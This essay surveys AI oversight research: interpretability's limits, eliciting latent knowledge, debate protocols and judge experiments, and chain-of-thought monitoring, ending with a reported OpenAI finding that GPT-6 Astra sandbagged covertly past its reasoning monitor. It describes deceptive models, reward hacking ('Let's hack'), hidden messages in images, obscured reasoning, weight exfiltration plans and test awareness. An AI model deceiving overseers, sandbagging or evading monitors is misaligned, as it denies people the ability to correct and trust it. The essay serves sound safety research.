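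This gives interpretability a real advantage, but the advantage comes from access to the weights, and a particular tool doesn't automatically share it. A tool takes only certain measurements, and two models can match on all of them and on every behavioral test while differing elsewhere. The argument from identical behavior then applies again, though to a smaller set of models that can't be told apart. Many tools also have the tester's problem of relying on a sample. The researchers who repaired the biography classifier worked out what each feature meant from a sample of the text that activated it, which amounts to testing a part of the network from outside.

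ARC has built its research around avoiding this. Its rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior, for a whole model or for any component. In one of its examples, someone wants to estimate what share of the numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. They check 100 numbers and find that 60 do. Sampling would give an estimate of 60 percent. ARC's kind of estimator starts at half, based on a reason to expect that share, and corrects for the 100 numbers checked, which leaves the estimate almost exactly at half. If half turns out to be wrong, ARC expects there to be some structural reason, which the estimator should take into account.

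Applied to a model, the same rule would make it possible to estimate how often the model causes a catastrophe without a single example of one. A deceptive model would gain nothing by behaving well on the samples. ARC can already use this approach to efficiently estimate the average output of simple networks with typical random weights, but it doesn't know how to do so for trained networks with complicated structure. *Returning to ARC*, by the organization's executive director, calls the plan "an ambitious bet".

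### Why a look inside gives no guarantee either

One reader of Christiano's 2018 essay, who doubted that transparency could give a guarantee, wrote that developers using adversarial training might find all the ways a model could fail, but that it would be very hard for them to know they had. The same applies to interpretability.

Formal proof would settle that, since a proof covers every input. The reader expected it to take far too much computation, with many more runs of the model than training needs. Christiano thought it might still be feasible to prove an undemanding property. Later theory partly supports both of them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects results showing that checking even simple properties of common kinds of network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The problem is harder still for one idealized version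 of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) claims a proof that no universal procedure can certify the safety of highly capable systems "infallibly, completely, and tractably".

All these results concern methods that must work on any network. Developers need to check only one network, and Christiano had suggested training it to be easy to check. The claimed theorem also does not rule out a procedure that gives up one of the three requirements. Hubinger's check for myopia gives up completeness, because it rejects harmless models along with deceptive ones.

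Cryptography provides a more troubling limit. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Inspecting the weights of a network scrambled this way would reveal no more than testing its behavior. ARC thinks a finished model could defeat any inspection, so it plans to watch the whole of training and record each new structure as it forms. Nobody has shown that ordinary training scrambles a network like this, but a developer who wants a guarantee has to rule it out, or at least have a reason to think it didn't happen.

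Developers can also weaken an inspection by repeatedly selecting models that pass it, as Christiano warned. Suppose a company trains 1,000 models, 100 of them deceptive, and has a scan that catches 90 percent of the deceptive ones with no false alarms. If the company discards every model the scan flags, 10 of the remaining 910 are deceptive, so the share falls from 10 percent to 1.1 percent. But the scan can't catch any of those 10, so running it again wouldn't help. Training directly against the scan is worse, because the training algorithm keeps adjusting the same model until it passes.

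Amodei therefore compared interpretability to a hidden test set, the data that machine learning researchers keep out of training so that they can check the result fairly. He concluded that companies should be very hesitant to train on what the tools report, and should limit how often they change a model in response to a scan, since each change leaks a little of the test into the training. Following this advice keeps the evidence independent but gives up on using it to steer training, which was the purpose of relaxed adversarial training. ARC's plan to train against its own estimates goes against the advice.

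### Which models need looking inside

In practice, whether overseers can do without interpretability depends on what has gone wrong with the model. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Sammy Martin, 2023) builds a scale on this idea, starting from a suggestion by Chris Olah, who had proposed microscope AI. Because nobody knows how hard alignment is, Martin ranks the possibilities by the least demanding technique that would align AI powerful enough to transform society.

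| Level | What would be enough | Why the levels below would fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training without dangerous goals or instructions | |
| 2 | Careful human feedback | Simple instructions leave out unusual cases |
| 3 | Human feedback extended by AI feedback | Human feedback is too thin |
| 4–5 | AI help in judging work that people can't judge alone and, at level 5, in improving the methods | Models learn to produce what a human judge wants to see |
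| 6 | The same kind of oversight with advanced interpretability | Models deceive even a perfect judge of behavior |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained models | Models also hide from interpretability |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance | Abilities jump too suddenly for safe experiments |
| 9 | A kind of AI other than deep learning | Deep learning systems can't be aligned |
| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible |

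On Martin's scale, amplification and debate belong to levels 4 and 5, so he thought they could be enough without interpretability in some possible worlds. Hubinger's remark amounts to the claim that the real world is at level 6 or above. Martin presented the order as his own attempt, and thought the largest jumps in difficulty were from level 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8. He also allowed that interpretability might be easier to develop than good oversight, even though it addresses a worse problem.

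The line between levels 5 and 6 separates two kinds of dishonest model. The first kind seeks only reward in the current episode, so it has no reason to give up reward now for a later opportunity. It cheats in training whenever it expects to get away with it, and a good enough judge can catch and correct it. A simulated robot hand once learned to look as if it were grasping a ball because that was enough to satisfy the people watching. One commenter on Martin's scale used this case to argue that human feedback itself selects for deception, long before a model can think strategically. Martin didn't want to call it deception because the system had no intention to deceive. Either way, a judge who can see the hand from another angle solves the problem without inspecting the model's weights.

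A model with goals that extend beyond the episode, like the robot that waits for its third run, can be honest for as long as anyone is judging it. Better judges only teach it to give better answers, so its record looks increasingly like an honest model's. Such a model is the deceptive twin in the argument from identical behavior. Martin put these models at level 6, where overseers need interpretability, and those that also manipulate their own training at level 7 or above, where interpretability fails as well.

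## Whether an overseer can learn what a model knows by questioning it

The lower levels of Martin's scale assume an overseer who can catch a cheating model. To do that, the overseer needs to know everything the model knows that bears on its output. Christiano named this requirement informed oversight in 2016. If questioning the model is enough to meet it, the overseer can judge outputs well without inspecting the model's internals. If not, some of the training feedback will be wrong, even for a model with no secret aims.

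### Why a smarter overseer may not know enough

Christiano's example is an agent that paints original pictures. Suppose an overseer scores each picture out of 10. The agent's own pictures average 6. A copy of an obscure masterpiece gets 9, or 0 if the overseer recognizes the source. If the overseer recognizes one source in a hundred, copies average 8.9, so training teaches the agent to plagiarize. The agent doesn't need to be deceptive in Hubinger's sense, because the overseer rewards copying.

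A more intelligent overseer might not do much better. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a system that writes novels. The system could be much less intelligent than its human judge and still disguise an existing novel with a simple rewriting scheme. A text search would miss the copy. The judge could easily spot it with both books side by side, but wouldn't know which book to compare.

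In their other example, even a lucky guess wouldn't help the overseer. System A draws pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure that A isn't hiding messages to system C in the finest details of the images, which would be random noise if there were no message. A encrypts its messages so that only C can read them, and to B they look exactly like noise, even if B is more intelligent than A.

jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, draws out what this means for training. B has to give all the cat pictures the same score, so it either rewards the ones with messages or fails to reward the clean ones. Training works as intended only if the overseer's score is an estimate of the output's real value that the agent can't improve on. The plagiarist can improve on it, since it knows that its picture is a copy and that 9 is too high.

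An overseer that gives a low score to anything it doesn't understand would throw away much of what makes the model useful. Training on large amounts of data can teach a model that certain actions work without showing anyone why. For example, a model that defends a computer network might learn that some harmless-looking traffic tends to come before an attack, while an overseer looking at the same traffic sees only a stream of bits. If the overseer approves only actions whose reasons it can follow, the model can never use what it has learned.

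### Reports and penalties

Christiano suggested that the model should produce a report along with each output, and Taylor and colleagues discuss how this might work. A model that wrote a novel would list the books it drew on, and the overseer would check them. Training would reward the model for an informative report, even when the information lowered the novel's score. It is hard to decide what a report should contain. A list of books would expose plagiarism but not a hidden message, and designers can't specify a report that covers problems they haven't thought of.

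Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposed making the punishment larger when the chance of detection is smaller. Suppose the overseer compares each picture with one painting chosen at random from a catalogue of a million, so it has a one-in-a-million chance of catching a copy. If copying earns 3 points more than honest work, a penalty of more than about 3 million points would make copying score worse on average.

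This works only if the catalogue always contains the painting in question and the agent correctly understands the penalty. The second condition is hard to meet with ordinary reinforcement learning, because it punishes the agent only when it gets caught, which may never happen in training at these odds. Saunders also left open how to estimate the chance of detection and how to find a suitable catalogue for offenses in general.

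Another option is to let the overseer see the agent's thought process. jessicat objected that the overseer would then have to understand something about how the agent's mind works, and wanted a solution that depended less on that understanding.

In amplification, the overseer can question copies of the model, but still needs a way to train those copies to answer truthfully when nobody can check. A copy knows which painting the agent had in mind, or at least has the same information in its weights, but its answer is another output that someone has to train.

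### The reporter and the tampered camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, made this problem precise. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery, which its owners can see only through a camera. The system's predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches for the sequence whose predicted video people would rate most highly, and carries it out.

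Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge by the video. The search may therefore find a plan in which a fake replaces the diamond, or in which somebody tampers with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there, because both would look excellent on video. More cameras would help for a while, but a sufficiently capable system could find plans that look good on all of them.

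The predictor could hardly have got the video right without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. To get the system to report it, they add a second output to the predictor, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on scenes in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can tell exactly what happened. They hope it will also answer truthfully about scenes that people can't follow.

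Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator puts into words the predictor's own information about where the diamond is. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and answers with that. When people can tell what happened, both give the same answers. If someone steals the diamond and tampers with the camera in a way that people wouldn't notice, the translator says that the diamond is gone, and the simulator says that it is on the pedestal.

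Training can't select between the direct translator and the human simulator when the labels are correct, because they get identical scores. If the people who label the scenes make mistakes, training favors the human simulator. For example, if they mislabel 20 of 10,000 scenes, the human simulator reproduces all 20 mistakes and gets a perfect score, while the direct translator is marked wrong on those 20 for answering truthfully. This resembles the argument about an honest model and its deceptive twin, but it doesn't assume that the model has bad aims. The model only has to learn to predict what people would say, and its training data consists of people's answers.

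Christiano and colleagues then tried to find data that would separate the two. In one attempt, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels the scene. If the camera has a hundred software flaws that people could think of, the operator might exploit one that an observer doesn't check. A reporter that copies the observer's beliefs would then get the answer wrong. But training could still produce a reporter that reasons as a person would and checks all hundred flaws. It would get all the operator's scenes right and still fail when the system exploits a flaw that no person could think of.

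*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers giving the people who label the scenes help from debate or amplification, and concludes that neither would solve the problem, even if every other objection to those methods had an answer. The report rejects a method if it can describe one plausible case, however unlikely, in which the method fails. Its argument therefore shows only that debate and amplification don't guarantee that an overseer can learn what a model knows. It doesn't follow that a real model trained this way would become a human simulator. The report says it isn't obvious whether training would produce a reporter that answers as a person would or one that says what the model knows.

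Their set-up is also hard to place in the dispute over black-box methods. It is white-box because the reporter reads the predictor's activations, but the overseer reads only the reporter's answers. An overseer who questions a model in ordinary conversation faces the same difficulty, since a model can learn to give the answers that people would believe. Reading the activations directly doesn't entirely remove the difficulty, because features for the truth and for what people would believe may be hard to tell apart.

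### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate relies on Bob to find and expose Alice's mistakes. The 2018 theorems guaranteed that he could by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters don't, so a dishonest Alice could make an argument whose flaws Bob can't find.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It isn't, and the Miller–Rabin test can quickly show this without finding the factors. Alice argues that no smaller number divides it. She splits the candidates into ten ranges and claims that each contains no divisor. Bob has to say which claim is false, but he doesn't know, so he picks a range at random and Alice splits it into ten again. They repeat this until they reach a single division that the judge can check, which takes more than 300 rounds. Bob's chance of choosing correctly every time is smaller than 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

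Alice doesn't know where the false claim is either. She has turned an easy question into one that neither of them can answer, and each of her ten claims sounds likely to be true. Here the judge could run the quick test too, but in other cases Bob may be just as sure that a long engineering argument is wrong, because such designs usually fail, and have no short proof. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments. The problem also harms honest debaters, because a judge who knows about the trick has reason to distrust every long argument, including the correct ones.

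### What the newer theorems prove

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge. Bob reads it all and points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice's trick fails because she would have to write out more divisions than any computer could perform.

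"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that the honest debater can win with about as much work as it takes to do the task properly, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. In one example, a debater named Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of its methods. She has to state how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say three quarters. If her opponent, Bob, objects, human raters judge only that question, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three quarters.

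The proof requires that people could in principle have checked the entire argument themselves, that the debaters predict human judgments very accurately, and that the conclusion isn't too sensitive to those judgments. If every judgment shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final verdict can shift by at most K points, where K measures this sensitivity. The number of human judgments needed grows with K², so the method stops saving work once K is about the square root of the number of steps.

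Even for K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require a fixed number of samples of human judgment on a disputed step, roughly ten million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

Writing everything out is also a lot of work. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to document how and why every part works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets her go back to breaking a claim into parts and examining only a few of them. Alice is now the prover. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each of her smaller claims and no longer has to find the mistake. Alice chooses one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and they then break up that claim in the same way. She earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she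 got its direction right. A human judges the last claim.

In the dispute about RSA-2048, Bob would say that each of the ten ranges has a 10 percent chance of containing the divisor. The range Alice picks probably doesn't contain it, so Bob is off by 10 percentage points. After another round of splitting, he is off by about one. Alice can't gain much by challenging him because she doesn't know any better than he does. This is close to jessicat's condition that the agent have no way to improve on the overseer's estimate.

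Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a suitable argument can win this game against any Bob. They also prove that for any strategy a dishonest Alice follows, some Bob with not too much more computing power than hers can keep her from profiting on average. Each additional part she splits her claims into multiplies the bound on Bob's work by about eight, so the number of parts has to be small.

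An argument is suitable if it is stable, meaning that small errors about its parts can't change its conclusion much. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. About 100 of the 400 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4 percent, even if the errors are correlated. But if an argument needs all ten of its steps to be right, and each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that the argument fails can be as high as 10 percent. With a hundred steps, it can be as high as 100 percent.

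Stability matters because Bob can answer a correct but delicate argument just as he answers a flawed one, by giving each of its ten steps a 10 percent chance of being false. The protocol can't distinguish the two arguments, so it rejects both, which may make a true answer lose but doesn't let a false one win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims, which tend to be delicate, in a form that a computer can check, and reserve debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

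Stability also reduces the amount of training needed. Suppose each claim has ten parts and the debate goes five levels deep. If Bob challenged parts at random, as in the older kind of debate, he would find a single hidden flaw about once in 100,000 debates. For arguments as stable as the one about the drug, the new protocol should give a useful signal after about a thousand debates.

The second condition is that Alice can correctly answer every question that comes up when she breaks down her argument. The theorem is therefore less helpful for the knowledge that was already hardest to oversee. The model that recognizes the traffic before an attack may be right but unable to support its view with smaller claims that it can also defend. In the game, it would lose to a careful Bob, and training would teach it to make only claims it can defend.

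An earlier version of the proof had a mistake in its main theorem, which came from the definition of stability. Three of the co-authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular question. To show that a good enough Bob exists, the proof uses a procedure that nobody could run, because it needs the true answers at every step. Whether ordinary training would find such a Bob remains an open question, as it did in the debate safety case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also list problems that their protocol doesn't solve. For example, people may be wrong in systematic ways, and debaters might hide information in the smaller claims, much as system A hides messages in pictures of cats.

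### What experiments with judges have found

None of the experiments so far has tested these protocols in full. They test the simpler question of whether a judge who hears a debate is right more often than a judge who gets some other kind of help. The usual comparison goes back to a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes their baseline, which they called consultancy. A single expert is told to argue for one answer, which is the right one in half the cases, so a judge who always trusts the expert is right half the time.

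In 2024, researchers replaced the expert with language models of different strengths. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate, which is consistent with the worry about feedback from a single persuasive model. Other work that year trained models to debate, or used weaker language models in place of human judges across many kinds of task. One of these experiments added a baseline called double consultancy, in which the judge hears a separate consultant for each answer. It was the strongest alternative to debate, so part of the benefit of debate may come from hearing both sides, whether or not they respond to each other.

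*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on human judges with opinions of their own, who assessed factual claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI advisers. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percent overall, and consultancy lowered it by 1.3 percent. With debate, the human judges were right 70.1 percent of the time, while language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 percent.

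The most recent results suggest that this advantage of AI judges isn't general. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* accounts for what judges believed before the debate, because a judge who already knew the answer would otherwise make debate look effective. Human judges improved, but results for AI judges varied with the model and the set-up. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.85 to 90.40 percent correct and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26 to 78.95 percent. Neither change is strong evidence alone, because if debate made no difference, chance would produce a change as large as GPT-5.2's about once in 23 tries and one as large as Claude Sonnet 4's about once in 15. But an improvement that depends on which model is judging is a poor basis for a training scheme that uses AI judges for nearly all its feedback.

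Any advantage an overseer has may not last. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a war game. The researchers rated overseers and the systems they oversaw on a scale like the one used for chess players. For a given gap in rating, debate gave the overseer the best chance. In all four games, the overseer's chance of success fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

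In experiments like these, each debater defends a position, and researchers measure success by whether the judge reaches the right answer. The experiments don't test debaters with a goal other than winning. Brown, Kirch and colleagues came closest, but their debaters underperformed on health questions only because the researchers had told them to.

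## Whether a model's written reasoning can stand in for interpretability

An overseer who questions a model gets answers that training has shaped to satisfy whoever grades them. Many recent models, called reasoning models, also work through a problem in ordinary language before they answer, sometimes at great length. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. Developers usually don't grade it directly and reward only the final answer. Hubinger's 2020 survey didn't consider such models, which came to dominate from about the end of 2024.

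Reading the chain of thought is a black-box method, but it gives some view of how the model reached its answer, because the model uses the text to get there. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. The text is therefore more like the carried digits in a long multiplication than an explanation added afterwards, which could be entirely wrong without changing the result.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) made the fullest case for relying on this view. It has about 40 authors from competing companies and from public and nonprofit institutes, including Hubinger, Irving, Nanda and Shah. They propose automated monitors that read the reasoning and flag suspicious passages, so that a developer can block the response, replace it or examine it more closely. Training on final answers strengthens whatever reasoning leads to good answers, regardless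 of how that reasoning looks. The reasoning may therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward, and "Let's sabotage" before manipulating data.

### Tasks that are too hard to do without writing

Korbak and colleagues derive from the design of the transformer that some reasoning has to appear in the text. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then writes one token, which is a word or part of a word. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through the tokens the model has written. Suppose a network has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. If the calculation has 1,000 steps and each depends on the one before, the network needs at least ten passes, and the text has to carry the results from the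 end of one pass to the start of the next.

In principle, the model could record those results in a private code. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they first learned language from human writing and tend to use it as people do.

Schulz (2025) outlined a safety case based on this idea in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*. Developers would show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning, and that a monitor would catch any dangerous reasoning it does write. For example, a model probably needs many steps of planning to copy its own weights out of a company's servers. If it can't plan this without writing, the monitor only has to recognize the plan in the text. The text can leave out other reasons, or include irrelevant ones, without weakening the case.

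This would partly answer the argument about the honest model and its deceptive twin. The twin can behave perfectly in every test, but if its betrayal requires a complicated plan, it has to write the plan down before carrying it out.

Korbak and colleagues think many of the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they leave open whether all do. A system with enough authority might do great damage with one short command. Even on a hard task, the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. A model might have to write out a long financial forecast while an unstated preference determines which starting assumption it uses.

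Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found that this problem is real. Earlier researchers had attributed monitoring failures to tasks that the model could do without writing out its reasoning. Bürger and colleagues replaced the division between tasks that require the text and tasks that don't with four levels of necessity, and tested monitors on hard, realistic prediction tasks. Monitoring failed at all three levels their experiments could measure. So for Schulz's argument to hold, the model must need to write out the dangerous part of its reasoning, not just some part of it.

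### How training changes the text

The other condition for relying on the text is that training hasn't rewarded the model for making its reasoning look good. In 2025, Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI studied what happens when developers train a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning. Their work supported the idea that such a monitor catches more misbehavior than one that checks only actions. But Schulz reports that it also showed models might learn to obscure their reasoning under realistic conditions.

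This is the problem Hubinger foresaw for relaxed adversarial training, where a penalty could remove either a bad goal or only its visible signs. Suppose a monitor flags 90 cheats in 1,000 tasks before the model is trained against it and 5 afterwards. The monitor would give the same count whether the model now cheats five times or still cheats 90 times and mentions it in only five.

Developers can also put pressure on the text without meaning to. Korbak and colleagues give several ways this could happen:

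- Rewards for short, tidy or inoffensive reasoning may make it a worse record of how the model decides.
- Rewards for good-looking answers may affect the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both.
- Developers who use a monitor to find and repair flaws in their training tasks may gradually select for models that the monitor doesn't catch.
- Much more training on outcomes alone may let the language drift away from anything people can read.

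They make no recommendation on whether companies should show the reasoning to users, since complaints about the reasoning could push companies to train it to look safe. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that a badly chosen reward for the answer can make the reasoning harder to monitor, and cites cases in which the reasoning was accidentally graded too.

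Some older proposals conflict with this advice. Leike and colleagues allowed users of recursive reward modeling to give feedback on an agent's thinking as well as its results. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out such feedback, because it might teach the agent to reason better and help with tasks whose results are hard to judge. But an overseer who grades the thinking can no longer treat it as independent evidence.

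Training may be able to restore readability that a model's reasoning has lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that makes the reasoning more informative about what the model will do, without using a monitor's verdicts as feedback. The method worked on models whose reasoning had become compressed or evasive in controlled experiments, but nobody has yet shown that it works on failures that arise on their own in stronger models.

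### How often the reasoning mentions what decided the answer

Many researchers take a model's written reasoning at face value. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against this practice, reports that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the ideal as information flowing from the prompt to the reasoning and from there to the answer. The reasoning is unfaithful if information goes straight from the prompt to the answer. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favors option C. If the model switches to C and its reasoning never mentions the remark, the hint bypassed the reasoning.

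*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs. Young counted how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. This rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models, and training method and model family predicted it better than size did. A 2025 study that Young cites found lower rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (25 percent) and DeepSeek-R1 (39 percent). In the same study, models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

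These rates are rough. When Young classified the same cases by three different methods, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Reading the reasoning is still far better than reading only the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4 percent of them the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8 percent it mentioned the hint in neither. A reader of the answers alone would therefore have missed about two thirds of the cases, while a reader of both would have missed only the 11.8 percent.

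Hint tests are also a hard case for monitoring, because choosing option C when the prompt suggests C takes no reasoning. Korbak and colleagues object that such tests don't separate what a model has to write from what it tends to write. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, likewise treats complete faithfulness as too high a standard in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It suggests thinking of the written reasoning as a scratchpad for work that takes memory or planning, so that developers should ask whether it contains enough information for monitoring. METR's experiments suggested that it might.

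The hint results show that a model's written reasoning is poor evidence about small influences. If the reasoning omits some of the reasons for a choice between A and C, it may also omit a reason for getting one question wrong on purpose. The results don't refute Schulz's safety case, because that case concerns long and difficult plans.

### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, and disclosed that monitoring the model's reasoning worked less well than it had for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the main findings, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the experiments.

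In the main set of tests, Astra did a task and a second model answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it or whether it had cheated on a programming task. OpenAI compared monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. The monitor that saw only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote at length, but it remained in two of the test environments, where a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave justifications that seemed unrelated to the change. The monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol, but the monitor that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

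OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute also measured two abilities that matter for whether the text can be trusted:

| Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following an instruction about the form or content of its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words (reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Solving mathematics problems without writing (the time a person needs for problems the model solves half the time) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

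The institute warned that its figure for mathematics may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data. The result still matters for the argument from the transformer's design, which shows only that sufficiently long reasoning must pass through the text. Astra can apparently do far more reasoning before it has to use the text.

Astra's ability to control its reasoning helped it avoid detection when OpenAI instructed it and Sol to underperform on questions about dangerous capabilities without being noticed. Both models lowered their scores from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. The monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate wrong answers, but less than 11 percent of Astra's. Monitoring actions doesn't help here, because a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would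 likely be unable to catch it reliably".

This is the exploration hacking problem again. The black-box monitor that worked for Jang and colleagues only had to catch models that reasoned openly about underperforming.

Other results were more favorable. OpenAI asked Astra to solve mathematics problems secretly while it did programming work, using only problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw everything always noticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide long reasoning inside unrelated text, so the case made by Korbak and colleagues still held for harmful tasks that require long reasoning. The reasoning also showed that Astra suspected it was being tested in 9.6 percent of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol, so developers can give those results less weight.

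In most of the evasion tests, OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so those tests measure its ability to evade them rather than its inclination. In the one exception, Astra was told to attack a decoy system but was not told to evade its monitors. When it learned that its reasoning was monitored, it wrote much less, and the monitor that saw only the reasoning missed more of the attacks. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught them all.

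OpenAI released Astra partly because it seemed better behaved than Sol. In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The comparison is encouraging, but Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so some of the difference could be misbehavior the monitor missed.

The cause of the decline is unclear. OpenAI was fairly confident that it hadn't put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning by grading it, yet during reinforcement learning Astra became better at controlling its reasoning and at working without writing it out. If OpenAI is right, avoiding direct grading of the reasoning wasn't enough to keep it informative.

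Changes in model design could leave even less of the reasoning in writing. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped Transformers", which send information through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more reasoning between written tokens. OpenAI didn't think this design explained Astra's greater control. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might go further until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

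OpenAI did at least publish the decline, as Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to do. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers make such reports systematically, with an indicator for each of the five conditions that monitoring needs in order to work. If each condition had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be only 59 percent.

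### Building agents that people can follow

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Joe Carlsmith discusses the chain of thought within a wider classification of methods. He separates behavioral science, which studies what an AI does and leaves its workings opaque, from transparency tools, which make some of the workings visible. He expects a lot from behavioral science because researchers can run one system on enormous numbers of inputs, change a detail of its training and run it again, which nobody can do with a human. He thinks people might come to trust an AI of roughly human ability more than a human to refuse a chance to seize power. But he doubts that behavioral methods alone could identify a competent schemer.

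Carlsmith sorts transparency tools into three kinds, one of which is interpretability. A "new paradigm" would replace machine learning with systems their designers understand from the start, as programmers understand their own code. He considers this the most speculative option and suggests it might come only with superintelligence. "Open agency" uses opaque networks to build agents that people can follow, at present mainly by reading their chain of thought.

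He compares an open agent to a corporation. Nobody can read the employees' minds, but an outsider can follow the firm's plans from its memos if the memos record what drives its decisions. An agent could likewise consist of many narrow AI systems that cooperate through written messages.

Amplification begins with something very similar. When a person asks three copies of M about two transit systems and weighs their replies, anyone can read the exchange. Training then teaches a single network to give the same verdict directly, so there is no longer an exchange to read. An open agent would keep the exchange and spend the compute to run it every time.

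Carlsmith expects that cost to be significant. A company could probably reach the same ability sooner and more cheaply by letting the parts share memory that people can't read, or by training the whole system together. He still sees a use for a system too expensive for ordinary work, since occasional trustworthy help from a very capable AI could advance alignment research. A superintelligent system may also be unable to do its thinking in concepts that people understand. Carlsmith notes that interpretability faces the same limit.

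The opaque parts could also have bad aims, and could cooperate by hiding messages in the text or by predicting what the others will do. Carlsmith suggests using parts too weak to plot. Where that isn't possible, developers could paraphrase the messages that pass between the parts to disrupt hidden codes. They could also alter the written reasoning and check that the agent's behavior changes to match.

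### Whether the need for interpretability has gone

Written reasoning weakens Hubinger's claim for some systems. If a model can do serious harm only by writing out a long plan, and hasn't learned to disguise such plans, a monitor that reads its reasoning can supply evidence of bad aims, which Hubinger expected to get only from transparency tools. The evidence so far suggests that this works for long, difficult tasks, and it is much easier than understanding a network. It also fits Nanda's portfolio of imperfect defenses, in which no defense has to be enough alone.

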